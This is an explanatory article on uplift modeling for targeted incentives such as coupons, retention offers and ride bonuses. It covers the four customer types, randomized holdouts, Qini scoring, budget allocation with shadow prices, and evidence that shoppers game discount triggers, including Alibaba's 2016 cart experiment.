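# AI systems that spend money to change human behavior, and how people game them

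## Targeted incentives and the idea of uplift

Companies and public bodies often pay people to change their behavior. For example, shops send coupons, ride-hailing companies add bonuses to drivers' fares, and governments subsidize purchases. An incentive-targeting system is software that selects who gets such an offer and sets its size. It is meant to spend money only on offers that change what people do.

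The abandoned online cart is a common example. A shopper puts goods in the cart, closes the page without paying, and a few hours later gets an email with a discount code. The shop sends it because it takes the unfinished purchase as a sign that the shopper is wavering, perhaps over the price. These offers often work. UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment* describes a 2016 experiment at Alibaba in which a cart coupon more than doubled the chance of a purchase.

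Shoppers noticed the pattern and were starting to abandon carts on purpose, according to a Daily Dot article relaying a Reuters story, which named Best Buy, Home Depot and Zappos among the retailers that send these coupons. By the summer of 2026 the trick had become ordinary consumer advice. Gioino (2026), in *Those bots sending discounts to your email is dynamic pricing in action*, gave Fortune readers a timetable from Decodo, a web data company that followed more than 1,500 products at 120 retailers through 2025. Fast-fashion shops typically sent the first discount four to twelve hours after the shopper left, and travel sites sometimes took only 15 minutes. Furniture and mattress sellers raised their offers over several emails, and the best one sometimes took a week or two to arrive. Neither article includes a count of shoppers who abandon carts to get a coupon, so it is hard to tell how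 common the practice is.

The incentive here is the discount. An incentive is anything of value that a payer offers in return for a behavior it wants. The trigger is the observable behavior or condition that makes the system offer the incentive, in this example a cart full of unpaid goods. A simple system sends the same coupon to everyone who sets off the trigger. More elaborate systems use machine learning to estimate from each person's record how much a coupon would change their behavior. *Estimating the Effect of Timing on Coupon Effectiveness* (2026), from a large e-commerce company, describes the usual arrangement, in which the company sets a threshold and gives the coupon to users whose estimated change meets it.

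### The four types of customer

Uplift is the change that an incentive causes in a person's behavior. It differs from the likelihood of buying, because many of the people most likely to buy after receiving a coupon would have bought anyway. A shop that sends its coupons to likely buyers will mostly give money away.

Marketing analysts sort customers by whether they would buy with an offer and whether they would buy without it. *Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 white paper from Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy in the field, sets out the four possible combinations, and *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) still uses nearly the same labels.

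| Type | Buys with the offer | Buys without it | Label in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-buyer | Yes | Yes | Sure Thing |
| Persuadable | Yes | No | Persuadable |
| Never-buyer | No | No | Lost Cause |
| Put off by the offer | No | Yes | Sleeping Dog, or Do-not-Disturb |

Only persuadable customers, who buy because of the coupon, repay its cost. Sending a coupon to someone who would never buy costs the shop little, since the coupon goes unused. Sending one to someone who would have bought anyway costs more, because the shop also gives up part of the full price it would have received.

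Offers can drive some people away, especially in campaigns to stop customers from leaving. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) describes a mobile phone operator whose retention campaign raised the share of customers who left from 9% to 10%. Customers who seem likely to leave are often already unhappy, and a call from the company can prompt them to leave sooner. The operator then limited the campaign to the 30% of customers for whom a model predicted a benefit. The share who left fell below 8%, and spending fell by 70%.

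Nobody can observe which type a given person is, because the shop either sends the coupon or does not, and so sees only what the person does in one of the two cases. Someone who gets a coupon and buys may be a persuadable or an always-buyer. Someone who gets no coupon and does not buy may be a persuadable or a never-buyer. Withholding the coupon from the same shopper a week later does not settle it, because by then the shopper has bought the item or has learned to expect a discount.

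*Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) calls this the field's biggest challenge compared with ordinary classification, the task of sorting cases into known categories. A spam filter can train on messages that people have already labeled, but there is no record of whether any given person is persuadable.

### Randomized trials and holdout groups

A shop can measure uplift only as an average across a group. It does so with a randomized trial, in which chance alone decides who receives the offer. The two resulting groups are alike on average in everything except the offer, so any difference in their later behavior beyond what luck would produce is caused by the offer. The people randomly chosen not to receive the offer are called the holdout group or, in many papers, the control group.

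In an example from Stochastic Solutions, 1.7% of the people who received a mailing buy, compared with 1.3% of the holdout group, so the uplift is 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the mailing included a coupon, every buyer used it, and the mailing put nobody off buying. Then of every 17 coupons redeemed, 13 went to people who would have bought anyway and 4 led to additional purchases.

Even this much depends on the assumption that the coupon put nobody off. The same two rates would appear if 1.0% of the customers were persuadables, 0.7% were always-buyers and 0.6% were people who would have bought without the coupon but not with it. A trial measures the net effect, and many mixtures of the four types can produce the same net effect.

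Targeting requires something finer than a single average for everybody, so analysts estimate uplift separately for people with different characteristics. In the usual notation, Y(1) is what a person would do with the incentive, Y(0) is what the same person would do without it, and X stands for the features the company can see, such as past purchases or time since the last visit. The quantity of interest is

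τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ],

the average difference among people whose features equal x. Its technical name is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. It remains an average: two shoppers with identical records get the same estimate even if one is a persuadable and the other an always-buyer.

Companies do not always have a trial to work from. Langen and Huber (2022), in *How causal machine learning can leverage marketing strategies*, estimated the effects of a retailer's coupons from ordinary sales records. This approach relies on the strong assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both who got a coupon and who bought. Only two of the five kinds of coupon they examined, those for drugstore items and "other food", raised sales by a statistically significant amount.

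### From purchase histories to uplift models

Targeted coupons are older than online shopping. In *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996) used households' purchase records to calculate how much a seller would gain by tailoring coupons to each household. Even a fairly short purchase history could produce a net revenue gain 2.5 times that of sending everyone the same coupon. Electronic coupon systems of the time mostly reacted to a single purchase, and even using that little information produced a gain 50% larger than sending everyone the same coupon. These figures come from a statistical model of household choice in which households had no reason to change their shopping to get a better coupon.

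In the same years, most direct marketers used "response models", which predict who will buy after receiving a mailing. Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy, describes a cross-selling campaign at a large North American bank. The bank mailed the 30% of customers its response model ranked highest and compared them with a holdout group. The mailing produced no extra sales and lost about $540,000 per million customers mailed, because the buyers the model identified would have bought without the letter. When the bank chose its 30% with an uplift model instead, it made about $1.3 million per million customers mailed. The consultancy sells this kind of modeling and altered the figures slightly for confidentiality, but the reason for the failure does not depend on the exact numbers.

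Radcliffe and Surry say they began working on the problem around 1996 and published their first paper on it in 1999. Others reached the same idea separately and gave it other names. Hansotia and Rukstales called it "incremental value modelling" in 2001 and 2002, and Lo, who worked in direct marketing at Fidelity Investments, called it "true lift" in 2002. Commercial software appeared from about 2000. REF's *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting*, a statement by two Scottish universities for Britain's national research assessment, lists US Bank, T-Mobile Austria and the Norwegian phone company Telenor among the users. It also says that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign used equivalent "persuasion" models to decide which voters to contact.

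Large platforms now run such systems on a larger scale than the early users did. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) reports a trial on more than 20 million customers of an American home-decor retailer, which emails each customer a daily coupon for between 10% and 20% off. The paper's algorithm raised revenue per customer by 4.5% over the retailer's previous method. *CanniUplift* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studies Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, describes uplift modeling as the standard tool for handing out coupons and "persuadable" users as its target. It also shows that a company has to be careful about whose uplift it counts. A $5 coupon from one seller may lead a shopper to buy a $30 item instead of a $90 item from another, so that the first seller records a gain while the platform's total sales fall.

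The Brazilian food-delivery platform iFood uses a fine-tuned language model to decide which discounts to offer customers who have stopped ordering. *LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-month trial comparing this model with iFood's earlier targeting method. With the model, the share of these customers who ordered was 1% higher in relative terms, and promotions cost 6% less. The comparison at the home-decor retailer was also with an earlier method. Such trials measure how much a better model adds, but not how much the discounts achieve altogether.

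Transport companies pay drivers as well as passengers. The ride-hailing company DiDi offers drivers bonuses to accept unattractive trips, and *D³-Subsidy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new system for setting these bonuses increased completed rides by 1.59% on the same budget. The bonus depends on the trip and on conditions in the city, not on who the driver is.

Gambling companies also use bonuses, and the behavior they want can be costly to the recipient. According to a New York Times investigation summarized in *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model* (Tupikova, 2026), the American betting company DraftKings had a model in 2023 that scored online casino customers by their expected losses for every promotion and directed bonuses to those with the highest scores. In November, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*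 (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the company had since told three members of Congress that it does not target likely losers, but had withheld its figures on losses and revenue.

### Honest response, gaming and fraud

People who change their behavior because of an incentive are usually doing what the payer hoped for. For example, a shopper might leave a sofa in the cart because it costs too much, then buy it after receiving 15% off. The shopper has responded honestly, and the shop has gained a sale.

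Gaming means changing one's behavior to get a payment without giving the payer the benefit it intended to buy. A shopper who has already decided to buy a sofa, but leaves it in the cart for a week to get a discount, is gaming, even though the shopper has not lied and may not have broken any rule.

Fraud is gaming that relies on false identities or on transactions that did not take place. A driver who orders a ride under an invented passenger's name, carries nobody and collects the bonus commits fraud. The line between fraud and other gaming is not always sharp. Decodo's advice in Gioino's article includes using a "different device, different account" so that the retailer cannot connect a purchase with weeks of eager browsing. A shopper who does this under their own name is hiding information from the retailer, but it becomes fraud if they invent a second person to claim a new-customer discount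 again.

Fraud leaves evidence that the payer can find, such as a false name or a ride with no passenger. Gaming is harder to detect because the honest sofa buyer and the one who is gaming the shop make the same clicks in the same order. They differ only in what they would have done without the coupon, which nobody can observe.

### Paying people who look persuadable

A system that cannot see who is persuadable has to infer it from other signs. *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro 2022) describes the problem this creates for a seller that wants to give coupons only to reluctant buyers and identifies them by signs such as browsing activity or past purchases. Once those signs bring a discount, willing buyers have a reason to produce them too.

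This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it to control behavior. Here the regularity is that people who set off a trigger tend to be persuadable, and the payment gives always-buyers a reason to set it off too.

A made-up example shows how the damage can look like success. Suppose 1,000 people a week leave goods in a shop's online carts: 300 persuadables, 100 always-buyers who were merely distracted, and 600 who will never buy. The shop sends all of them a coupon and makes 400 sales, of which 300 are extra, so the uplift is 30 percentage points. Then 1,000 always-buyers who used to pay at once learn about the coupon and start leaving their carts to wait for it. The shop now sends 2,000 coupons and makes 1,400 sales from them. The share of recipients who buy has risen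 from 40% to 70%, and a manager who looks only at that number will want to expand the program. But only 300 of the sales are extra, as before, so uplift has halved to 15 points. The shop now gives nearly five discounts for each extra sale, up from fewer than one and a half. A holdout group would reveal the fall in uplift, but it would not identify the 1,000 newcomers.

How much a payer loses this way depends partly on which behavior triggers the incentive. At the home-decor retailer, Baek and colleagues found that the best discounts tended to go to customers who opened the most emails. Opening an email takes almost no effort, but the retailer wants people to read its emails, and the researchers count the incentive to do so as an advantage. When an always-buyer fills a cart and abandons it, however, the shop gains nothing and the sale is delayed.

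## How the system decides whom to pay and how much

A company that wants to pay only persuadable customers has to decide what to offer each person, often every day. It first hands out offers at random and records who buys. It uses these records to fit a model that predicts each customer's chance of buying with each possible offer and with none. An offer's estimated uplift is the difference between the prediction with that offer and the prediction with none. A separate program then uses these estimates to divide the budget among the customers, and the company measures the result against a holdout group. *SACO* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes prediction followed by allocation as the dominant approach in coupon research.

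Mercari, Japan's largest app for sales between private individuals, attaches coupons to listed items that have failed to sell and notifies the people who have "liked" them. Yang and Sekine (2024), in *Optimizing Item-based Marketing Promotion Efficiency in C2C Marketplace*, trained the system's model on 7 million items. Coupons were assigned randomly, and a holdout group got none. For each item, the system now chooses the coupon with the highest estimated return among those that raise the chance of a sale by at least a required minimum. Without that minimum, it would tend to pick tiny coupons, which can have a high return but produce very few extra sales.

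### Why predicting who will buy or leave is the wrong target

A company might hope to avoid the cost of random offers by predicting what its customers will do. Suppose a shop earns a $20 margin on each sale and sends a $5 coupon to three groups of 1,000 customers. Everyone who buys uses the coupon.

| Group | Purchases without coupon | Purchases with coupon | Margin on extra sales | Cost of coupons | Change in profit |
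|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular buyers | 800 | 820 | $400 | $4,100 | −$3,700 |
| Hesitant buyers | 100 | 300 | $4,000 | $1,500 | +$2,500 |
| Rare buyers | 20 | 30 | $200 | $150 | +$50 |

A model that predicts who will buy ranks the regular buyers first, and the shop loses $3,700 on them because it gives 820 discounts to gain 20 sales. If the model instead predicts who will not buy, it ranks the rare buyers first, and discounts for them earn the shop $50. Discounts for the hesitant buyers would earn $2,500, but these buyers are in the middle of both rankings.

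The coupon costs a quarter of the margin, so it pays only if more than a quarter of the people who use it would not have bought otherwise. That share is 67% among hesitant buyers, 33% among rare buyers and about 2% among regulars. Ranking by uplift alone is therefore not enough either. The coupon raises purchases by 2 percentage points among regular buyers and by only 1 point among rare buyers, but of these two groups, the shop makes money only on the rare buyers. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* uses a model that ranks customers by the profit an offer adds after its cost. In two field experiments, this approach produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

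Companies that try to stop customers from leaving have often aimed at the wrong people. They estimate each customer's risk of leaving, or churning, and send offers to those at the highest risk. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) examined this practice with two field experiments. A wireless company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their phones, and a North American membership organization added a gift to its renewal notices. Both chose the recipients at random. Ascarza used the results to model how strongly different customers respond, then compared targeting customers by responsiveness with targeting them by risk.

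According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, choosing which customers to contact by their responsiveness instead of their risk of leaving cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Contacting the customers at highest risk sometimes increased churn. The comparison is a simulation (Grewal, 2019, *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*), so no company had yet run the better campaign, but it is based on how real customers responded to randomly assigned offers.

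A service provider had been messaging every customer with a low predicted chance of staying. *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports that an uplift model that picked only 6.5% of customers raised retention by 2.35%, in relative terms, over that rule. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, found that the customers with the very lowest scores reacted badly to the messages. The direction agrees with Ascarza's result, but the size is hard to believe. *Segment Discovery* also reports a 3.9% gain over sending no messages. If that figure covers the whole customer base, the messages must have raised retention among the chosen 6.5% by an amount equal to 60% of the average rate.

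Poor performance measures can keep a company targeting the wrong people. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) gives the example of a retention team judged by the share of contacted customers who stay. The team can do very well by contacting customers who had no plans to leave.

### Two ways to estimate uplift

Uplift is usually a small difference between two small numbers, so estimating it takes a lot of data. If 1% of customers buy without a coupon and 1.1% buy with one, a shop needs about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs even more people to learn whether the difference is larger for some customers than for others.

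*Uplift Regression* (2019) describes two common ways to estimate a coupon's effect on each customer from trial data. The first, the two-model method, fits one model to the people who got the coupon and another to the people who did not. The analyst runs a shopper's record through both models and subtracts the second prediction from the first. If the models predict a 6% chance of buying with the coupon and 4% without it, the shopper's estimated uplift is 2 percentage points.

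The single-model method fits one model to everybody, with the coupon, past purchases and other features as inputs. The analyst runs each shopper's record through the model twice, once with the coupon and once without it. In a simple regression, the analyst also has to add interaction terms, which allow the coupon to have a larger effect on some kinds of customer than on others.

Two separate models make separate errors, and the difference between their predictions may consist mostly of error. A single model is fitted to predict purchases, which usually depend much less on a coupon than on a customer's habits, so it may give the coupon almost no weight.

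### Scoring a ranking with the Qini curve

Since nobody can observe an individual customer's uplift, analysts check whether the model puts customers in a useful order. They take trial data that played no part in fitting the model, sort everyone from the highest predicted uplift to the lowest, and compare purchases with and without the coupon at each point down the list. The result is the Qini curve, a relative of the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure inequality. pylift's *Introduction to uplift*, a guide to a software package, defines it as

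Q(φ) = n_t(φ) / N_t − n_c(φ) / N_c.

Here φ is the fraction of the list counted from the top. N_t is the number of people in the trial who got the coupon, and n_t(φ) is the number of them who are in that top fraction and bought. N_c and n_c(φ) are the same counts for the holdout group.

Suppose the shop with the $5 coupon runs a trial on 6,000 people. It gives the coupon to 1,000 people from each of the three groups and puts another 1,000 from each in the holdout group. Multiplying the curve by 3,000 gives the number of extra sales the shop gets by sending coupons to the top part of the list.

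| Order of the list | Top third | Top two-thirds | Everyone | Qini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By uplift | 200 | 220 | 230 | 63 |
| By chance of buying | 20 | 220 | 230 | 3 |
| By chance of not buying | 10 | 210 | 230 | −3 |
| Random | 77 | 153 | 230 | 0 |

The Qini score is the area between a list's curve and the straight line that a random order would produce. In these units, it is the average number of extra sales the list gains over a random order, across every possible cutoff. Ranking people by how likely they are to buy scores almost no better than a random order. The score leaves out cost, and the best list in the table still puts the unprofitable regular buyers ahead of the rare ones. Some analysts also use the score while fitting a model, as *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) does for an insurance company's retention campaign.

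In *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the two estimation methods at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They built three artificial datasets so that they knew every user's true response, and measured how well each method estimated the coupon's effect with a version of the Qini score suited to coupons of several sizes. The two-model method scored 32, 20 and 57. The single model scored only 6, −2 and 18, although it was slightly better on all three datasets at predicting who would click without a coupon.

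*FunnelCausalNet* (2026), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues who work on AMap, Alibaba's mapping service, found that the single model did better on artificial data with eight coupon levels. Both methods ranked customers about equally well, but the error in the estimated effect on each customer's spending was more than four times as large with separate models, probably because the 10,000 customers were split among nine models, leaving only about 1,100 for each.

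Fixing the general shape of the coupon's effect in advance can keep a single model from ignoring it. At the home-decor retailer, Baek and colleagues wrote the chance that a customer with features x buys when offered discount v as

q(x,v) = σ( α(x) + (v − 0.15) β(x) ).

α(x) represents how likely the customer is to buy with a 15% coupon, and β(x) represents how much a larger or smaller coupon changes that. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The same increase in the sum raises the probability less when a customer is already almost certain to buy. For example, an increase that raises a 50% chance to 73% raises a 95% chance only to 98%. The researchers estimated α from days when customers had 15% coupons, then estimated β from the full 90-day records of 360,000 customers.

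Estimated sensitivity was higher for customers who had recently visited their carts, clicked on emails or often used coupons. It was lower for those who had received a large coupon in the past week, which fits the idea that customers grow used to discounts.

The Kuaishou system assumes the same general shape for the coupon's effect. When its designers removed that assumption and let the network learn the effect freely, it predicted clicks almost as well, but its Qini score on company data fell from 0.0293 to 0.0004.

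### Dividing the budget with a shadow price

If there is only one kind of coupon, a company can rank customers by the return on each dollar and work down the list until the money runs out. If coupons come in several sizes, it also has to choose a size for each customer, and a larger coupon for one leaves less money for the others. With millions of customers, there are too many combinations to compare, but a shadow price reduces the problem to a separate, simple choice for each customer.

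Baek and colleagues' algorithm gives each customer the discount v, from a menu of 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% and 20%, that maximizes

(1 − λv) q(x,v),

where λ is the shadow price. The formula treats every order as equally large, because the researchers found the amounts too erratic to predict. When λ is 1, the expression is the expected revenue after the discount. Raising λ makes each dollar of discount count as more than a dollar, and so leads to smaller coupons.

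A shop offers either 10% or 20% off. Among 1,000 hesitant customers, 10 buy with the smaller coupon and 14 with the larger one. Among 1,000 regular customers, 50 buy with the smaller coupon and 52 with the larger one. At λ = 1, the hesitant customers score 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 for the smaller coupon and 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 for the larger, so they get 20% off. The regular customers score 0.9 × 50 = 45.0 and 0.8 × 52 = 41.6, so they get 10% off. If the budget is tight and λ rises to 3, the hesitant customers score 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 and 0.4 × 14 = 5.6, so they get 10% off too.

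The formula comes from a standard method for maximizing one total while capping another. The retailer wants the largest possible sum of (1 − v)q, its revenue, while keeping the sum of vq, the discounts, within a budget. Subtracting a penalty μ for each dollar of discount gives

(1 − v)q − μvq = (1 − (1 + μ)v)q,

so λ equals 1 + μ. The penalty μ is the revenue that a further dollar of discounts must bring in to be worth spending. Moving the hesitant customers from 10% to 20% off adds 2.2 units of revenue for 1.8 units of discount, or about 1.2 per unit. They therefore keep the larger coupon until μ reaches 1.2 and λ reaches 2.2.

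Each day an employee of the retailer calculates what the coupons would cost at λ = 1. If the total exceeds that day's budget, the employee searches for the smallest λ that brings it within budget. Once λ is set, the program can treat each customer separately, which makes the method fast. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a similar method chose among eight coupon levels for a million customers in about 0.13 seconds. A conventional linear program, which considers all the customers together, ran out of memory with far fewer customers.

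The calculation maximizes whatever quantity the company puts into it, whether that is revenue, profit or, as reportedly at DraftKings, gamblers' expected losses.

### Testing the allocation

In May and June 2024, the home-decor retailer tested the new algorithm by using it to give coupons to a random half of 20 million customers. The other half stayed with the old algorithm, which grouped customers mostly by how long they had been with the retailer and how much they spent, and generally gave everyone in a group the same discount. The retailer adjusted λ every day to match the old algorithm's budget. Over the 11 days for which the retailer shared results, the new algorithm brought in 4.5% more revenue and 5.6% more profit before fixed costs.

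The new algorithm sent 11.6% more of the 12% coupons, and revenue from orders that used them tripled. Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that the small coupons were now going to people who would have bought anyway. That is plausible, but the random split directly supports only the overall gain, because different kinds of customers held 12% coupons in the two halves of the trial. Everyone in the trial got at least 10% off, so the retailer had no holdout group without a discount.

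For each coupon value, Kuaishou's system divides the added chance of a click by the expected cost, then picks the value with the highest ratio. It issues the coupon only if that ratio clears a threshold. In a live test on 10% of the platform's traffic, the system brought in 18% more coupon revenue than an older one that estimated ordinary behavior and the coupon's effect with separate models.

One drawback of the ratio is that it can favor small coupons. The platform pays for coupons on all the clicks they accompany, including those that would have happened anyway. On the response curve that Yang and colleagues assume at Kuaishou, when a coupon's value doubles, the share of those clicks that the coupon caused less than doubles. If people redeem large and small coupons at the same rate, the smallest coupon always has the highest ratio. A platform that followed the rule literally would use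 it to choose who gets a coupon but would never give anyone a large one. Mercari guards against this by requiring a minimum uplift.

The AMap system also accounts for how much people spend. A hotel coupon can change both whether a traveler books and how expensive a room she chooses, so the model estimates the chance of a booking and its likely value, and multiplies them. A travel platform keeps only a commission, 20% to 30% according to Zhang and colleagues, so each dollar of subsidy has to bring in $3.30 to $5 of extra bookings to pay for itself.

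In a test on nearly 5 million records from a randomized trial of hotel coupons, the system earned an estimated $4.94 in bookings per dollar of subsidy when the goal was to raise bookings by 10%, and $3.60 when the goal was 60%. The best competing methods came within about ten cents for both goals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The last dollars of subsidy also return less than the average. The average return was $4.30 per dollar at a goal of 30% and $4.01 at a goal of 40%, which implies that the extra subsidy needed to get from 30% to 40% brought in only about $3.30 per dollar. With a 25% commission, the program as a whole would still break even at 40%, but the extra subsidy would lose money.

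The AMap figures come from testing a rule on data from a past trial. Yang, Li and Jobson (2022) also used this method at Mercari in *Personalized Promotion Decision Making Based on Direct and Enduring Effect Predictions*. The original trial randomly gave each customer one of several coupons or none. The analyst keeps only the customers who happened to get what the new rule would have given them, weights them to represent everyone, and compares their purchases with those of the holdout group. This requires no new coupons, but it discards much of the data and cannot show how customers will behave once they have learned what the new rule rewards.

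### How the system fails when nobody games it

Companies often train their models on records of past campaigns instead of a randomized trial, and those records reflect the choices of whatever system was running at the time. Suppose the shop with three groups of customers had sent coupons only to its regular buyers. Its records would show that 82% of the people with coupons bought something, compared with 6% of everyone else, and a careless analyst would put the uplift at 76 percentage points. The true uplift among regular buyers is 2 points. Comparing regular buyers with one another would not correct the error, because they all received coupons.

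Analysts can correct for the old system's choices if, among every kind of customer, it gave coupons to some and not others. *Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 68 weeks of records from the ride-hailing company Lyft. It estimates each rider's chance of getting a coupon in a given week and gives more weight to the unlikely cases, so a rider who had a one-in-ten chance of a coupon and got one counts ten times. As in Langen and Huber's study of a retailer's coupons, the correction works only if the records leave out nothing important.

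Baek and colleagues also trained their model on past campaigns, but they had better reason to trust the result because they could see all the information the old algorithm had used. During the trial, the retailer also gave 150,000 customers a random discount each day, and that data needs no such correction.

A model can also estimate uplift correctly but over too short a period. The home-decor retailer's algorithm maximizes the next day's revenue. Ramachandiran and colleagues looked further ahead. They sorted Lyft's riders into eight groups by how recently and how often they had ridden and how much they had spent, then estimated how a coupon changes a rider's chance of moving from one group to another.

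A rule that maximized the immediate return favored dormant riders, whose immediate response was strongest, while one that maximized long-run value spent more on new riders, who might form a habit. The researchers estimate that the long-run rule would make riders 8% more valuable to Lyft than the short-run rule, and 19% more valuable than the company's past practice. Both figures depend on a model of rider behavior fitted to past records, and the paper includes no live test.

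Mercari gained from planning two rounds of coupons together, since an item that does not sell with its first coupon may get another. Yang and Sekine report that this raised the return on coupons from 101% to 173%, with the same required increase in sales. They had to correct for bias in this case too, because the second round included only items that had failed to sell in the first. Kong and colleagues train a model on customers' whole histories of coupons and purchases. On public, artificial and company data, the model brought in an average of 3.6% more revenue than competing methods.

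Sometimes a coupon only moves a sale forward in time. A shopper who would have bought detergent next week buys it today, or buys three bottles and does not need more for months. Sales rise during the promotion and dip afterwards. Suppose that 125 of the 200 extra sales to the shop's hesitant buyers would have happened later that month at full price. Only the other 75 are new. They bring in $1,500, which is what the coupons cost, so the $2,500 profit disappears.

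Yang and colleagues at Mercari looked for this effect in two promotions, each sent to at least 600,000 people who had stopped buying. The coupons were valid for five days, but the researchers counted purchases for four weeks and compared them with those of randomly selected customers who received no coupon. They trained one model on purchases over the four weeks and another only on purchases during the promotion. At the same cost, the coupons chosen using the four-week model produced significantly more additional spending over the four weeks.

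A company can use a holdout group to detect purchases that coupons only moved earlier, but only if it keeps counting sales after the coupons expire. The researchers did not try to follow customers for a year, because by then other promotions would also have affected what they bought.

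## Customers who imitate the people the system wants to pay

Willing buyers have a reason to imitate hesitant ones. The best evidence on the extent to which they do this comes from Alibaba, which tested cart coupons on more than 100 million customers of 11,000 retailers in spring 2016.

### The Alibaba cart experiment

*Olin study* (Greenbaum, 2019) reports that from March 12 to April 11, Alibaba offered discounts to randomly selected customers who had left products in their carts for more than 24 hours. Customers who met the same condition but got no offer formed the holdout group. *The long-term and spillover effects of price promotions on retailing platforms* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) found that the offers doubled sales of the discounted products on the day of the promotion.

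The median discount was 13%, and it lasted only a few hours. A third of the recipients never saw it. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the coupon made recipients overall 116% more likely to buy, and those who saw it 173% more likely. The overall figure is lower because it includes the recipients who never saw the coupon.

Over the next month, customers who had received coupons viewed 0.53% more products than those who had not. They also added a 0.41% higher share of the products they viewed to their carts and paid 0.02% less for the same items. These figures come from UCLA Anderson Review's account of an earlier draft, which refers to 1 million users, so the published estimates may differ a little.

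The changes are tiny. Someone who would have viewed 1,000 products and put 100 of them in the cart now viewed about 1,005 and put in 101. On $1 billion of sales, a price drop of 0.02% costs sellers $200,000. But a small average change can come from a large change in a few people. If only one customer in a hundred responded, the share of viewed products that customer put in the cart rose by about 41%.

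A permanent program would probably change behavior more. Alibaba's customers had one month to work out the rule from their own experience, whereas shoppers today can read in Fortune how many hours to wait. The comparison may also understate the effect, because customers in the holdout group could have heard about the coupons from customers in the other group and started filling their carts too.

It is harder to say why customers filled their carts. They may have been trying to get coupons, but they may also have come to like the app more or started using the cart as a list of things to consider. Zhang and colleagues write only that customers were "possibly" hoping for more promotions. Later accounts are less careful. Greenbaum quotes Zhang as saying that people kept things in their carts for longer, and Munro writes that customers left items in their carts that they might otherwise have bought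 immediately. The share of viewed products that people add to their carts cannot show either. Evidence of gaming would have to show that customers who used to pay at once had started waiting a day.

The lower prices are also weak evidence of gaming. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers searched harder for bargains, but finding a cheaper seller does not trick anyone into paying for a change in behavior.

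The results were mixed for Alibaba. Customers visited more products and bought more often, but they also hunted for bargains at shops that had never offered them a cart coupon. A seller who offers coupons gets the extra sale, while other sellers bear part of the cost of teaching customers to expect discounts. Lingxiu Dong, one of the researchers, told Greenbaum that sellers who notice this have a reason to offer their own deals. The risk for the platform is that sellers will keep undercutting one another.

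Accounts of what Alibaba did next differ. Greenbaum, writing for the business school where two of the researchers worked, says the company ended the cart promotions because of the results. UCLA Anderson Review says Alibaba chose not to expand them aggressively, became "more cautious" about other targeted promotions and began to consider rewards other than money. The second account is probably safer to rely on because it quotes the researchers. Alibaba did not give up on targeted coupons. Its 2026 CanniUplift model is designed to correct for customers who intended to buy anyway, according to Communicate Online's *New Alibaba AI delivers 4% sales boost without bigger discounts*.

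### Complaining to the algorithm

Before the Lunar New Year holiday in 2025, a Chinese internet user called Lan He complained repeatedly about airfares on social media, naming four booking platforms and threatening to uninstall all their apps if prices kept rising. Five days later, the ticket she wanted from Kunming to Jian had fallen from 1,200 yuan to less than 500 yuan (about $68). Feng reports in *China’s Lunar New Year travellers try to outsmart algorithms for cheaper fares* that Lan credited her posts for the drop, and that the platforms did not respond to requests for comment.

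Shine's *Savvy young men snag the best deals by outsmarting the algorithms* has a similar story about a traveler who complained repeatedly that he could not afford a flight, then saw the price drop from 4,309 yuan to 1,903. Several travel platforms replied that fares depend on many things and that nobody knows whether his messages had any effect.

There are good reasons to doubt that they did. Airfares change a lot in five days, and people whose fares rose after they complained have no success to report. For the trick to work, a booking platform would also have to link a post on another company's site to the right customer and be able to change the price. Even Guo Ru, a product manager at a large Chinese internet company who shares such tips online, told Sixth Tone (*China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More*, 2026) that airlines often set the fares themselves and that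 likes and comments on unrelated platforms usually matter very little.

A researcher could run a fair test without much difficulty by opening several hundred pairs of similar accounts, posting complaints from one randomly chosen account in each pair, and then searching for the same flight from both at the same moment. The press stories compare one traveler's price on two different days, which is little evidence of the cause.

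Other tricks rely on information that an app certainly has. Shine describes food-delivery apps that give new customers bonuses of 12 or 13 yuan and cut the bonuses to 6 or 7 yuan once they order regularly. It also describes customers who uninstall an app and reinstall it a few days later to collect a bonus. Chen Liang, who teaches strategy at Singapore Management University, says platforms may offer more to users who interact less or seem uninterested, although he expects the long-term effect on prices to be limited.

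An uplift system can be expected to withhold discounts from regular customers, because they seem likely to buy anyway. At Lyft, for example, the rule that maximized the immediate return favored dormant riders. A regular customer of a food delivery app who learns this can stop ordering for a week and look like someone the app is about to lose. To do so, they have to cook or use a competitor that week.

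Some Chinese shoppers instead try to stop apps from profiling them. Sixth Tone describes a group of users who all have the same pink dinosaur as their profile picture, clear their cookies regularly and browse in private mode. An app with no record of a shopper may also treat her as a new customer, and new customers often get the largest coupons.

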